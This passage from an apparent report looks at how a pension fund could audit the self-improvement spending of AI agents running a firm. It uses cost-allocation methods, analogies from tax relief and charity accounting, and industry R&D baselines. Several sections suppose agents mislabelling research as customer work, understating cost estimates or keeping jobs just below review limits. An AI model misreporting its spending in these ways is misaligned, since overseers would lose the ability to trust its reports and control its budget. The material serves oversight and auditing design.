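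The last column below adds the next model's share of the run's cost to the $20 million that Ostler spends on experiments and its final training run, then divides the total by Ostler's $80 million of compute.

| Method for the next model's part | Railway's product | Next model | Self-improvement share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | $8 million | $2 million | 27.5% |
| Shapley value | $6 million | $4 million | 30% |
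| Stand-alone cost | $4 million | $6 million | 32.5% |

Ostler can defend any of these, so its share ranges from 27.5% to 32.5%. That range is still much narrower than the gap between the 25% it gets by ignoring the run and the 37.5% it gets by counting all of it.

### What each method assumes

Charging the next model only its incremental cost treats it as a by-product. This method assumes Ostler would have trained the railway's model anyway, so it charges all $4 million of the shared work to the railway's product. This favours agents who want to report little self-improvement. If the railway's fee depended on Ostler's costs, the method would also favour the pension fund over the railway.

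Charging the stand-alone cost makes the opposite assumption, that Ostler needed the base for its next model anyway and the railway's product added little to the cost. A railway whose price is based on cost would prefer this method, and it gives a suspicious owner the highest figure that passes the ceiling test.

The Shapley value splits the shared work equally, on the assumption that neither purpose came first. Shapley derived it from a few conditions, including that the charges add up to the total, that a use which adds no cost is charged nothing, and that uses with identical costs are charged the same. In *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs*, Shubik (1984) recalls proposing in 1962 that a firm whose departments make their own decisions could adopt these conditions as accounting conventions. That would suit a firm like Ostler, where one group of agents might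 run the railway's service and another the research.

Its weakness is that the answer depends on how Ostler lists its uses. If the agents list fares and refunds as two services, each needing the $4 million of shared work plus $2 million of its own, three uses split the shared work and the next model's part falls from $4 million to about $3.3 million. If they divided the railway's product evenly into ten services, that part would fall to about $2.4 million. The run stays the same in each case, as do the next model's floor of $2 million and ceiling of $6 million.

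All three methods also rely on the cost of runs that never happened, which Ostler's agents would probably estimate. If they claimed a run for the railway alone would have cost $9.5 million, the next model's floor would drop to $0.5 million and its Shapley value to $3.25 million. The ceiling wouldn't change, because it depends only on what a run for the next model alone would have cost. But the agents could lower the ceiling by understating that cost, so an auditor should compare both estimates with the cost of earlier runs.

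Young and colleagues find that no method is best in every case, and that the choice depends heavily on how reliable the cost estimates are. They sometimes prefer a crude rule, such as dividing costs in proportion to population, because nobody disputes the numbers. They are most critical of a method common for American reservoirs, which charges each use its incremental cost and divides the rest in proportion to the remaining benefits. Under that method, some users can pay less when the total cost rises. An auditor would want to avoid it, since a more expensive run could reduce the reported self-improvement share.

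With many uses, there may be no division of the costs that everyone should accept. In another of their examples, seven users together save 63, but any five of them could save 48 on their own. An equal split gives any five users only 45, and any other split leaves some group of five with even less. This can't happen with only two uses, but it could at a company that uses one training run for a dozen products.

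### Charity appeals that also inform

US charities face a similar problem when they mail a leaflet that explains the warning signs of a stroke and also asks for money. The printing and postage costs serve both purposes, and a charity looks better to donors if it reports those costs as health education.

Thomson Reuters' *Fund-Raising Costs Worksheet* says that when a charity's activity combines fundraising with charitable work, the accounting rule generally counts the whole cost as fundraising, the less flattering category, unless the activity meets criteria of purpose, audience and content. The California Attorney General's *Abuse of Joint Cost Allocation*, which warns donors about misuse of the rule, says the charity must show that the activity meets them.

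The leaflet's purpose has to include carrying out the charity's programme or running the organization. Recipients may meet the audience test if the charity chose them because they need the advice or can act on it, according to the accounting firm Kahn Litwin. The content has to call for a specific action that helps the mission, such as learning the signs of a stroke, and explain why the action is needed if that isn't obvious.

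A charity that passes all three can divide the cost. CapinCrouse, another accounting firm, describes two methods. The first divides the shared cost in proportion to each part's direct costs. At Ostler, these are $4 million for the railway's product and $2 million for the next model, so the next model would get a third of the shared $4 million, for a total of $3.3 million. The second divides the total cost in proportion to stand-alone costs, which would give the next model $4.3 million. The charity must also disclose that it has allocated joint costs.

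Accountants disagreed about these tests from the start. The Journal of Accountancy reported that many commenters thought the rule would overstate fundraising costs, while others thought it was so permissive that it would understate them.

For Ostler, the equivalent rule would count the whole run as self-improvement unless the agents showed otherwise. They might have to show that the railway had asked for the improvement, that the training examples came from problems its passengers actually have, and that the railway could check the result, for instance by counting wrongly refused refunds. Putting the burden of proof on the agents is sound, because they know why they did the run and the pension fund doesn't.

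Charities usually can't treat computers as general overhead, either. The standard PwC quotes says that information technology generally benefits several functions, and that its cost should generally be divided among those that benefit directly.

### Telephone networks with two kinds of customer

American telephone companies used the same cables and exchanges for regulated services, where customers often had no alternative, and for unregulated services, where the companies competed. When regulators based prices on costs, a company had an incentive to assign too much of the shared cost to its regulated services, because it could then charge those customers more.

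The rules of the FCC (2020), the federal regulator, tell companies to assign each cost directly to one side whenever possible. They group the remaining costs into similar categories and divide each by the first of these methods that works:

1. Analyse what caused the cost.
2. Link it to another cost that the company has already divided.
3. Divide it in the same ratio as all the costs that the company could assign.

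Suppose Ostler had to use the last method for the $4 million of shared work. It can trace $44 million of compute to customers (answering passengers plus the railway's part of the run) and $22 million to self-improvement (experiments, the final run and the next model's part). Self-improvement is a third of the traced compute, so a third of the shared work would go to the next model, bringing the next model's total to $3.3 million again.

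The rule for equipment is tougher. The company forecasts three years of use, finds the year when the unregulated side's share of use is highest, and divides the investment by that year's proportions. Ostler used the $40 million of chips 80% for self-improvement in the first year, falling to 20% in the fourth. Dividing by actual use assigns $20 million to self-improvement, but this rule would assign it $32 million. Such a rule protects customers who can't leave, and discourages companies from buying equipment for a private venture and later handing it to those customers.

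Regulators stopped trying to find the correct way to split the cost of ordinary telephone lines that carried both local and long-distance calls. Since 1986, a regulation in the eCFR has allocated a flat 25% of that cost to interstate service. Nobody can manipulate a fixed share with a forecast, but it also doesn't change when use does. If Ostler allocated 25% of the cost of every shared run to the next model, its agents could use the runs almost entirely for their own purposes without raising the reported share.

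Much of this system has since fallen out of use. The FCC released companies under price caps from many of the cost rules, and it wrote in 2026 that it had received none of certain related cost reports in nearly two decades. A price cap limits what customers pay regardless of the company's reported costs, so the company gains much less by moving costs to the customers' side. Ostler's railway is in a similar position while its fee is fixed. The pension fund isn't, because any money the agents waste comes out of the fund's profit.

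### Each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues instead that each model is like a separate business, which should repay what it cost to train. In the version The Decoder reports, every model is profitable but the company loses money every year. A model costs $100 million to train in 2023 and earns $200 million in 2024, but the company loses $800 million in 2024 because it also spends $1 billion on the model's successor.

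He gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a version that includes the cost of serving customers. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. In the year it brings in that money, the company also spends $10 billion on the next model, so the company loses $7 billion. If the next model earns ten times as much after running costs, and its successor costs another $10 billion instead of $100 billion, the company makes $20 billion. Heavy spending on a successor could therefore be a sign of growth, and principals would have to wait for the growth to slow to see the profit.

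Patel objected that training the next model is part of staying in business. A company that stopped would make money for about two months and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* adds that open-source competitors shorten how long a company can charge high prices for an expensive model.

Some evidence suggests that models have a short earning period. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Customers naturally switch to the newest model on offer, so this doesn't prove they would leave if no new one appeared. GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for only four months, and a Google model had arguably overtaken it within three.

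GPT-5 is also a real case of the joint-cost problem. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that OpenAI earned about $6 billion during those four months and spent about $4 billion running its models, for a gross profit of $2 billion. They found "no conceptually clean way" to decide how much of the company's R&D belonged to GPT-5. As an illustration, they used the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D in the four months before the release, and concluded that GPT-5 hadn't repaid it.

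They also point out that this research probably informed later models. If 60% or more of the $5 billion belonged to those models, GPT-5 repaid its share. But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research that the $5 billion leaves out. Counting staff, marketing and administration costs, OpenAI only about broke even before R&D, so on that basis GPT-5 could hardly have repaid any of its research. Whether a model pays for itself can therefore depend on the same allocation of costs that treating each model as a separate business was supposed to make unnecessary.

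The argument is easiest to abuse by counting only the final run. Suppose Ostler's $5 million run produces a model that saves $8 million over its lifetime. The model seems to have made $3 million, but the experiments behind it cost another $15 million, so the project lost $12 million.

A company can make a profit while it keeps training successors, so Patel's objection is too strong if it rules this out. Anthropic reported its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, while it was still developing new models (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*). Rijo puts its operating loss in the next quarter at $567 million, less than that quarter's non-cash charge for donations. Amodei expects profits to last because only a few companies can afford to compete, as in cloud computing, and because their models differ more than cloud services do. That is plausible,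 but two quarters of very fast growth are not enough to test it.

Part of what an organization spends on a successor may therefore go toward keeping its current customers. That part is probably large at a frontier AI company and smaller at Ostler, which has a contract with the railway and no rival releasing a better refund desk every three months. An AI manager could claim this about every successor, so it should have to name the customers it expects to lose without it.

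The pension fund can also avoid dividing costs between generations of models by totaling the costs and returns of several generations. If Ostler's research over five years cost $100 million and the resulting models saved or earned $60 million, the research lost $40 million no matter how its cost is divided among the models. Only the spending on models that haven't finished saving or earning money remains in dispute.

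### Choosing a rule before the year starts

A principal who suspects overspending should use the next model's stand-alone cost, $6 million for Ostler's shared run, as the main figure. This figure counts all the shared work as self-improvement, so the agents can't reduce it by calling the next model a by-product or listing more customer services.

Counting the whole $10 million, as the charity rule does by default, rewards waste, even though it seems stricter. The agents could lower the reported figure to $6 million by doing two separate runs, which would cost the fund an extra $4 million. Counting the whole run is still useful as a penalty when agents provide no credible estimates.

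The incremental figure, rather than the stand-alone one, is the one to use when deciding whether to stop the agents from developing a successor. If the fund had forbidden that work, Ostler would have saved only $2 million on this run, because it would still have needed the railway's model. The fund therefore needs both ends of the range.

Reporting a range also makes it harder to hide a change in spending behind a change in method. Suppose Ostler's experiments and final run rise from $20 million to $21 million while total compute stays the same. If the agents can choose a method each year, they could use stand-alone cost in the first year and incremental cost in the second, and report that the share fell from 32.5% to about 29%. Under fixed rules, both ends of the range would rise by about one percentage point.

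Fixing the rules means writing down in advance what counts as a separate use, where cost estimates come from and how to treat idle chips. Large telephone companies had to file a similar document, a manual that, according to FindLaw, had to explain how they separated their costs and describe each unregulated activity.

The width of the range is also useful. Ostler's $4 million of shared work makes it five percentage points wide. If the agents moved more of their training into runs that serve both purposes, and the shared work grew to $12 million, the range would be 15 points wide. Training that way might be efficient, but the fund would rely much more on the agents' own account of what the runs were for.

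## Evidence that organizations relabel spending when labels matter

Even if Ostler's accounting rules are fixed in advance, its agents have to decide which category each job belongs in. That decision has financial consequences when a category brings a reward or a penalty. Tax reliefs and charity accounts show how human organizations have classified spending under similar incentives.

### A tax cut at a threshold in China

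China offers a lower corporate tax rate to firms that spend enough on R&D. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied this programme in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturing firms a year from 2008 to 2011. Approved firms paid 15% instead of the usual 25%. To qualify, a large firm had to report R&D of at least 3% of sales, a medium-sized firm 4% and a small firm 6%. Firms also had to meet conditions on staff and products.

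Economists call such a threshold a *notch*, because crossing it changes the tax on all of a firm's profit. Suppose a large firm has sales of 1 billion yuan, profit of 100 million and R&D of 25 million. If it relabels 5 million yuan of office costs as R&D, it reaches the 3% threshold and its tax falls from 25 million yuan to 15 million, though it has done no extra research.

The number of firms spikes at R&D intensities of 3%, 4% and 6%, and firms of each size bunch only at their own threshold. Without the notch, the number should change smoothly as R&D intensity rises. Large foreign-owned firms, which had other tax breaks until 2008, started bunching at 3% only after that year's reform. This is good evidence that the tax cut caused the spikes.

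Chen and colleagues measured the response by fitting a smooth curve to the numbers of firms well away from the threshold and extending it across the range near the threshold. For example, if the curve predicts 200 firms just below the threshold and 150 just above it, but the records show 120 and 230, then about 80 firms have moved up to get the tax cut. They estimated that the programme raised reported R&D in 2011 by about 25% among large firms near the threshold, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones.

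A firm can also reach the threshold by hiring scientists, so bunching alone doesn't prove relabelling. The evidence of relabelling is in the firms' other costs. Chinese accounts put R&D under administrative expenses, along with items such as office salaries and travel. These other expenses drop suddenly at the threshold. At large firms the drop equals 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. There is no such drop at the thresholds for firms of other sizes.

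Part of the drop could have an innocent explanation, since some firms may have shifted spending from administration to research or started counting research they used to overlook. Chen and colleagues fitted a model of large firms' choices and estimated that relabelling made up 24.2% of reported R&D, on average, at firms that crossed the threshold because of the tax cut. The figure ranged from 4.3% at the tenth percentile of firms to 42.3% at the ninetieth, so the average is a poor estimate for any single firm. The tax cut also increased real research by 16.4% at the median firm.

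### Error and fraud in Britain's research relief

HMRC, the British tax authority, estimates error and fraud in R&D tax relief by examining samples of claims. Its latest estimate, published in July 2026, is that they made up 6.4% of the relief for 2023-24, or £493 million, with a range of 3.8% to 11.1%. The rate was 11.1% in the scheme for small and medium-sized firms and 3.2% in a separate scheme open to larger ones.

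| Year | All R&D relief | Small-firm scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2023-24 | 6.4% | 11.1% |
| 2022-23 | 9.9% | 14.7% |
| 2021-22 | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| 2020-21 | 16.7% | 24.4% |

The overall figure for 2022-23 comes from Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025), and the small-firm figure comes from ABGI UK's *HMRC Annual Report and Accounts 2024/2025* (2025). The figures for the two earlier years are from HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024). HMRC projects 5.3% for both 2024-25 and 2025-26. According to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts*, error and fraud were still large enough for the auditor to qualify his opinion on the accounts.

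These percentages measure all relief that HMRC should not have given, including relief given because of honest mistakes, so they aren't comparable with the 24.2% in China. About half of small-firm claims for 2021-22 were at least partly wrong, and 30% were entirely wrong. In an illustrative example from HMRC, an adviser persuades a restaurant to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000 and the adviser keeps £1,600 of it, but the restaurant later has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. NotLtd's *HMRC targets specialist agents in crackdown on R&D tax credit fraud* reports that claims prepared with specialist advisers were more likely to break the rules.

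HMRC only partly understood the problem until it began checking small firms' claims at random. Its ordinary checks target suspicious claims, and 77% of these checks led to a correction in 2023-24. An auditor at Ostler who examined only suspicious jobs would similarly overestimate how much of the log was wrong and learn little about the jobs that looked normal.

### Charities that reported no fundraising costs

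US charities divide their expenses between programmes, administration and fundraising on a public tax form. A charity looks better to donors when it reports less of its spending as fundraising. The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* reports that 37% of charities with at least $50,000 in private gifts in 2000 claimed to have spent nothing on fundraising. So did more than 18% of charities that raised $5 million or more. Some of these zeros may be correct, for example where a related organization raises the money.

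Krishnan, Yetman and Yetman (2006), in *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations*, found that charities' reports of zero fundraising costs were at least partly due to misreporting. Michelle Yetman described the method in an interview (Byrne 2024, *Thought Leadership At UC-Davis Graduate School Of Management*). The researchers searched charities' websites for signs of fundraising and, where they could, compared each charity's tax form with its audited accounts, which often showed fundraising costs that the form left out.

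The researchers then tested whether the misreporting was deliberate. Earlier work had linked reported expenses to donations and managers' pay, so the researchers estimated how much each charity and its managers stood to gain from a better ratio. Those with more to gain were more likely to misreport, a pattern that confusion about the form alone would be unlikely to produce. UT Austin News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance* (2020) describes later research that also links misreporting to managers' pay.

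Some misreporting does come from confusion. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* describes an organization where the audit team's figures showed more than $500,000 of fundraising costs. Almost a year later, nobody at the organization had noticed the reporting error or could explain it.

*Misreporting Fundraising* had a better check, because states collect separate reports on telemarketing campaigns. It compared these reports with the charities' tax forms and found that 74% of the forms failed to report telemarketing expenses properly. Because 74% is a share of forms, the share of money misreported could be much smaller or larger.

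### Which way the incentive points

The charities are the closest parallel to Ostler because they moved an unpopular cost into a category that donors like. Scrutiny of self-improvement spending would give Ostler a similar incentive to label it as product work. Tax relief gives firms the opposite incentive, to label ordinary work as R&D.

The right correction to a reported figure depends on whether the organization is overstating or understating its spending. If a firm reports $20 million of R&D to get a tax cut and 24.2% of that is other spending relabelled as R&D, the true figure is about $15 million. If Ostler reports $20 million of self-improvement and has hidden 24.2% of the true total in customer work, the true figure is about $26 million, or 33% of its compute spending instead of 25%. The Ostler calculation is only an illustration, because the Chinese data don't show that firms would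 hide research at the same rate as they exaggerate it.

A US company might face both incentives at once. Auditors could then compare its tax return with its self-improvement report, much as Krishnan and colleagues compared two sets of charity accounts. If the company claimed a training run as research on its tax return but called it product work in the report, the auditors could ask why. A mismatch would not prove that either document was wrong, because the two use different definitions.

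The bunching method needs many observations, and there are only a few frontier AI companies, but a single organization runs thousands of computing jobs. Suppose an auditor reviews every tailoring job at Ostler above 10,000 chip-hours, and the log shows 60 jobs between 9,000 and 10,000 chip-hours but only five between 10,000 and 11,000. Ostler's agents are probably keeping jobs under the limit to avoid review. The auditor would still have to inspect the jobs just below the limit to find out whether any were really experiments for the next model.

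### When AI systems keep the books

The Chinese study is most helpful for showing where to look for relabelling. Firms moved costs between loosely defined categories in their own accounts. Chen and colleagues found no sign that the firms manipulated sales, and inventing purchases was difficult because the tax authority had records of invoices between businesses. At Ostler, cloud invoices can confirm how many chip-hours the agents bought, but not whether a coding agent was working for the railway or on the next model. The agents supply that label, so relabelling would be easiest there.

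A fuller log doesn't remove this problem. The agents aren't paid, but if reporting less spending on self-improvement protected their research budget, they could gain from a wrong label much as the restaurant's adviser did.

AI bookkeepers would probably make fewer careless mistakes than a small charity does. But if they misunderstood a category, they might repeat the mistake in every job, whereas the errors of many human clerks would partly cancel out. A repeated mistake is at least easy to find in a random sample.

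Deliberate relabelling might be cheaper for AI agents than for people. In Chen and colleagues' model, exaggerating R&D a little costs firms little, but the cost rises steeply as they exaggerate more. An AI agent could write a plausible project description for every relabelled job at almost no expense, so paperwork that deters a restaurant owner may not deter it. But none of these studies tested AI agents, and the link between pay and misreporting at charities is weak evidence about how a model would behave.

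### What reduced misreporting

Britain has the largest measured improvement, with estimated error and fraud in R&D claims falling from 17.6% in 2021-22 to 6.4% in 2023-24. In the small-firm scheme, the rate fell from 25.8% to 11.1%. HMRC had increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500, and it checked 17% of claims in 2023-24, up from 10% a year earlier. From August 2023, every claim had to name a responsible company officer and any advisers, and include extra information that about half of claimants had previously not provided.

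HMRC also stopped most advisers from receiving their clients' payments directly. More than 90% of claims that were fraudulent or showed signs of fraud had used a bank account in someone else's name. The restriction took effect mainly in April 2024, so it can explain little of the fall up to 2023-24.

So many changes overlapped that nobody can say how much each one contributed. The exact size of the fall is also uncertain. The difference between the small-firm rates for 2022-23 and 2023-24 is not statistically significant, and HMRC changed how it estimates errors in large companies' claims for the latest year. ABGI UK notes an earlier accounting change that affects comparisons with the years before 2022-23. Still, the small-firm rate fell by more than half, which is too much to attribute only to a change of method.

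Some of the improvement came from firms that stopped claiming. Small-firm claims fell by 23% between 2021-22 and 2022-23. The value of claims fell most in hospitality and in arts, entertainment and recreation, where HMRC expects little research. But Challinor's *HMRC ANNUAL REPORT 2024-25* (2025) points out that companies also withdrew valid claims, and TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* reports that tribunals found HMRC had wrongly refused legitimate ones. Checks took 246 days on average in 2023-24. If Ostler reported its computing use every two weeks, it would publish 17 reports during a check of that length.

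*Advance approval* is harder to evaluate. Chinese firms must apply for the lower tax rate and pass a special audit, which lets the authorities concentrate on fewer firms. Chen and colleagues could not observe the programme without these audits, so they simulated replacing it with an ordinary tax credit that every firm could claim. In their model, if firms relabelled 24% of their R&D under the credit, its tax cost relative to the extra real research would be 4.13, compared with 2.5 for the existing programme. The credit would become the cheaper policy if the authorities could keep relabelling below about 14%.

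Britain now requires advance notice of claims, and Challinor reports that it has consulted on approving them in advance. The pension fund could apply the idea to Ostler by requiring its auditor to approve the label of any customer training run that costs more than $1 million before the run starts. There would be few such runs, and the agents would have to explain each run's purpose before they knew how the model turned out.

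Krishnan and colleagues found that charities were less likely to misreport when the stricter rule narrowed how they could classify costs that serve both fundraising and education, and when they used an outside accountant. *Charities' Zero-Sum Filing Game*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, reports that charities had fought such rules even though misreporting put honest charities at a disadvantage in competing for gifts. Tax inspectors were little help, because the charities' forms produce no tax and, as Yetman told Byrne, the IRS rarely audits them. A report on self-improvement spending would produce no tax either, so the principals would probably have to pay for the audit themselves.

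Principals can also reduce the reward for relabelling. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, with the threshold at 6%, lowering the special tax rate from 21% to 10% increased the reward and raised the relabelled share of R&D by almost ten percentage points. If the pension fund halted all of Ostler's research whenever the reported share passed 25%, the agents would have much more to gain from moving a job into another category than if the fund first asked them to explain the increase.

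## Research spending across industries as a baseline

Even if Ostler's agents label every job honestly, the pension fund still has to judge whether $20 million a year is too much to spend on experiments and the next model. It can compare that amount with other companies' research spending. Official statistics report such spending as R&D intensity, a share of revenue, so the comparable figure is Ostler's 16% of revenue rather than its 25% of compute.

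### Official figures

The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US federal agency, surveys businesses about their research. All but one of these figures come from NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*.

| US companies, 2023 | R&D as a share of domestic sales |
|---|---|
| Cars and parts | about 3.2% |
| All industries | 5.1% |
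| Software publishers | 14.6% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 17.8% |
| Research services | 21.5% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 25.8% |

The figure for cars is $32.6 billion of research spending divided by $1,015 billion of sales. The research amount comes from NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign R&D paid for by the company and others*, and the sales amount comes from NCSES's *Worldwide, domestic, and foreign sales for companies located in the United States*.

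The all-industry figure covers only companies that did or paid for at least $50,000 of R&D, so the share of sales spent on research is lower across the whole economy. The figure is also total research spending divided by total sales, which gives large companies most of the weight. If one company sells $1 billion and spends 5% of that on research, while ten small ones each sell $10 million and spend 50%, together they spend about 9%, although no single company spends that share. In the survey, companies with 10 to 249 employees spent 11% of sales on research, and those with 25,000 or more spent 4.6%.

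The European Commission's *2025 Industrial Research & Development Investment Scoreboard* uses the accounts of the world's 2,000 largest research spenders, which spent €1,446 billion on research in 2024. Software companies accounted for 24.9% of that, computer and electronics hardware for 22.0%, health for 19.9% and cars for 13.6%. Because these are shares of total research spending rather than of each industry's sales, cars can rank high despite a low R&D intensity. The five largest spenders were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. Schonfeld & Associates (2025), a market-research publisher, lists Intel as the largest research spender in semiconductors, with $16 billion. General Motors, Toyota and Ford each spent more than $8 billion, at least half as much as Intel, though the US car industry's R&D intensity is only about an eighth of the semiconductor industry's.

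The baseline can change quickly. NCSES put R&D spending at 41% of sales for research services in 2021, almost twice the 2023 figure, and at 20% for semiconductors. Some of the change may come from reporting, because NCSES warns that in 2023 some companies stopped counting spending that didn't meet the definition of R&D, which noticeably lowered the national total. This may also help explain why the car industry's share fell from the 3.7% given for 2022 in NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by the company and performed by the company*, even though the 2022 figure leaves out research that others paid for. Comparisons over time may soon become even harder, because this survey ended after the 2024 edition and a broader one now collects the data, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey (BERD)*.

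### Why industries differ

Products that become obsolete quickly need more research per dollar of sales. If a company spends $100 million developing a product that sells $500 million a year, research spending equals 2% of the product's sales if it lasts ten years and 10% if it lasts two.

Research also raises sales much more in some industries than in others, and some companies can protect their results better. These differences can greatly affect research spending. In the chemical industry, drug makers spent 16.9% of sales on R&D in 2022, while other chemical makers spent 1.2%, according to NCSES's *Sales, R&D, R&D intensity, and employment for companies*. A new drug can treat patients who had no good alternative, and a patent keeps exact copies off the market for years. A slightly better solvent has to compete on price with the solvents customers already use. The figures can't separate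 the effect of larger sales from that of stronger patents, because drug makers usually have both.

AI companies' products become outdated unusually fast. Anthropic, for example, earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old. A better model can also attract many new customers. How well companies can protect their research is harder to assess, because they can keep a model's parameters secret but rivals often match its abilities within months. Such fast imitation reduces the reward for each piece of research but also forces companies to replace their models sooner, so it could raise or lower R&D intensity.

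Ostler has less reason to spend, because under its fixed fee research pays only by cutting costs until the contract comes up for renewal.

### Young biotechnology firms and AI companies

A company with little to sell yet can spend more on research than it makes in sales. In 2023, US companies with fewer than ten employees spent 31% of sales on R&D in the industries covered by NCSES's *Domestic sales and domestic R&D performed by the company*. Biotechnology research companies of that size spent 94%, and those with fewer than five employees spent 105%.

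The ratios are high largely because research spending comes years before the sales it leads to. Suppose a biotechnology firm spends $20 million a year on research for twenty years. It earns $2 million a year from licences in the first decade and $200 million a year from a new drug in the second. Its R&D intensity is 1,000% in the first decade, 10% in the second, and about 20% over the whole period. A firm whose drug fails never earns the later revenue. The official figures group companies by size, not age, so the 105% combines start-ups with small, long-established laboratories. The ratio for start-ups alone could be far higher.

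The AI companies with usable figures for 2025 look more like these small biotechnology firms than like ordinary software publishers. The table below uses Epoch AI's data. Official R&D figures include researchers' pay but R&D compute does not, so the last column adds all staff pay to give an upper estimate.

| Company and period | R&D compute as a share of revenue | R&D compute plus all staff costs, as a share of revenue |
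|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 91% | up to 156% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | 268% | up to 358% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 678% | up to 944% |

Anthropic's upper figure is especially generous because Epoch couldn't separate its staff costs from other expenses.

For an ordinary profitable company, R&D is a similar share of sales and of costs. With a 10% profit margin, R&D of 5.1% of sales is 5.7% of costs. The two shares differ much more at Z.ai, where R&D compute was only 59% of expenses.

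Anthropic's R&D spending has since fallen as a share of revenue because its sales grew so fast. In the first half of 2026, its R&D compute alone was at least 27% of revenue, close to the semiconductor industry's R&D intensity.

The biotechnology comparison makes research spending above 100% of revenue less alarming in a young company, but it doesn't show that the spending will be profitable. A drug maker can earn money from one successful drug for years, whereas an AI company may have to replace its best model within months. An AI company's research spending might therefore stay high relative to its revenue long after it has found customers.

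### A better product or a better manager

Ostler's research produces the model that will set its next research budget, whereas successful research at a drug company produces a better drug and leaves the same directors in charge of the budget. The industry ratios can't show how much ordinary companies spend on improving the way they make decisions, because the NCSES definition of R&D covers new and better processes as well as products, and the ratios don't separate the two.

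An AI-run organization's research on its own systems can improve its manager, which could justify more spending than usual. A better manager might save money on phone lines, insurance and compute, while a better drug helps only with sales of that drug. But a bias in the manager can also grow from one generation to the next. Human managers can overspend on their own departments too, but a drug company's research doesn't produce its next managers. If each new model increases the ratio of the research budget to what the fund would want by 10%, a budget that started at the right level is 61% too high after five generations.

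An industry's average spending may also be the wrong amount to aim for. Companies may all overspend because each is trying to keep up with the others, or underspend because rivals can copy the results for free. A pension fund that told Ostler to match the average would repeat any such mistake.

The choice of industry matters at least as much. Ostler's 16% is close to software publishers' 14.6%, but it is about nine times the 1.8% that Schonfeld & Associates' *2023 R&D To Sales Ratios by Industry Sector* gives for transport, communications and utilities, a rough figure from company accounts. Ostler could be classed as a software company or, based on the work the railway hired it to do, as a refund desk.

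The fund also has to measure Ostler's spending the way the survey does. If only $1 million of the $5 million final run is experimental enough to count as R&D, Ostler's comparable figure is $16 million, or about 13% of revenue. If Ostler bought its chips, the figure should include each year's depreciation on the chips used for research, not their full purchase price, as the survey does for equipment.

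### Staff training and internal IT

For an organization that uses AI but doesn't sell it, spending on staff training and internal IT may be a closer baseline than R&D spending. A firm with human clerks improves its service mainly by training them and giving them better tools, and it would record most of this spending as ordinary running costs.

Suppose a firm called Pell uses human clerks to handle refunds for another railway, also for $125 million a year. It spends $3 million on training, including the clerks' wages during classes, and $7 million on IT, of which $5 million keeps existing systems running and $2 million pays for better ones. Pell spends $5 million, or 4% of revenue, on improving its staff and tools, compared with Ostler's 16%. Counting the whole IT budget would raise Pell's figure to 8%, but the extra $5 million is more like Ostler's spending on running its models than like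 research spending.

The comparison is still unfair to Ostler in one way, because Pell paid for little of the education that taught its clerks to read, write and reason, while Ostler would have to pay for the equivalent if it pretrained its own model. Pell's 4% would be a more reasonable guide if Ostler started from a model that another company had already pretrained.

Pell's 4% is a starting point for questions about Ostler's spending, not a limit, because copying makes training a model cheaper relative to its benefits. Pell has to pay for each clerk's time in class, and it loses the knowledge when the clerk leaves. Ostler can train one model and run thousands of copies. That could reduce its spending, since it needs to train only once, or justify more, since a small improvement applies to every call.

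Training for Pell's managers is the closest counterpart to research that improves Ostler's decision-maker. If Pell spent $200,000 on management courses and Ostler's agents spent $5 million on a model mainly to improve their own planning, the fund should ask what the extra planning ability had achieved. This comparison works less well for an AI company, because it trains models to develop the product it sells. Software and semiconductor companies are probably better peers. However, the St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) reports a surge in AI-related R&D, so comparing an AI company with the software industry increasingly means comparing it partly with other AI companies.

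### Choosing peers for Ostler

A useful peer group for Ostler would contain firms of similar size and age that do similar work under similar contracts. They should also obtain their models in a similar way, because a firm that rents a model pays for someone else's research in the rental price. The fund would have to collect the figures itself or through an industry body, since official statistics combine firms that differ in all these ways.

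Suppose the fund finds 19 such firms, which spend between 3% and 8% of revenue on improving their staff, models and tools. Ostler spends 16%, twice the highest share among them, and that gap is worth investigating. Ranking first alone would mean much less, because one firm in any group of 20 must rank first.

The fund would learn more from a change over time. Suppose Ostler spent 6% of revenue before its agents took over the budget, when its peers averaged 5%. Two years later, Ostler spends 16% and its peers average 7%. If Ostler would otherwise have risen by as much as its peers, two points of its ten-point rise reflect the general trend and the other eight need another explanation. A new contract or an ageing model could account for them, so the fund should also check whether refunds became cheaper or more accurate. A large unexplained rise with no improvement in the service would be fairly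 strong evidence of overspending.

Some of the peers should have human managers. If all 19 firms let the same AI model set their budgets, they might all overspend for the same reason, and Ostler's spending would look normal. Human managers have biases too, but they are less likely to share that one. Ostler's budgets from before the agents took over would provide a similar check.

Ostler's agents could also learn the peer average and relabel jobs to keep the reported share close to it. The fund should be suspicious of unusually low figures too. If Ostler reported 2% while its peers spent 7%, and its models improved just as fast, its agents might have found a cheaper method, or they might have recorded research as customer service. The log of computing jobs could help an auditor tell which happened.

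## Economic models of how much to spend, and the effect of rivals

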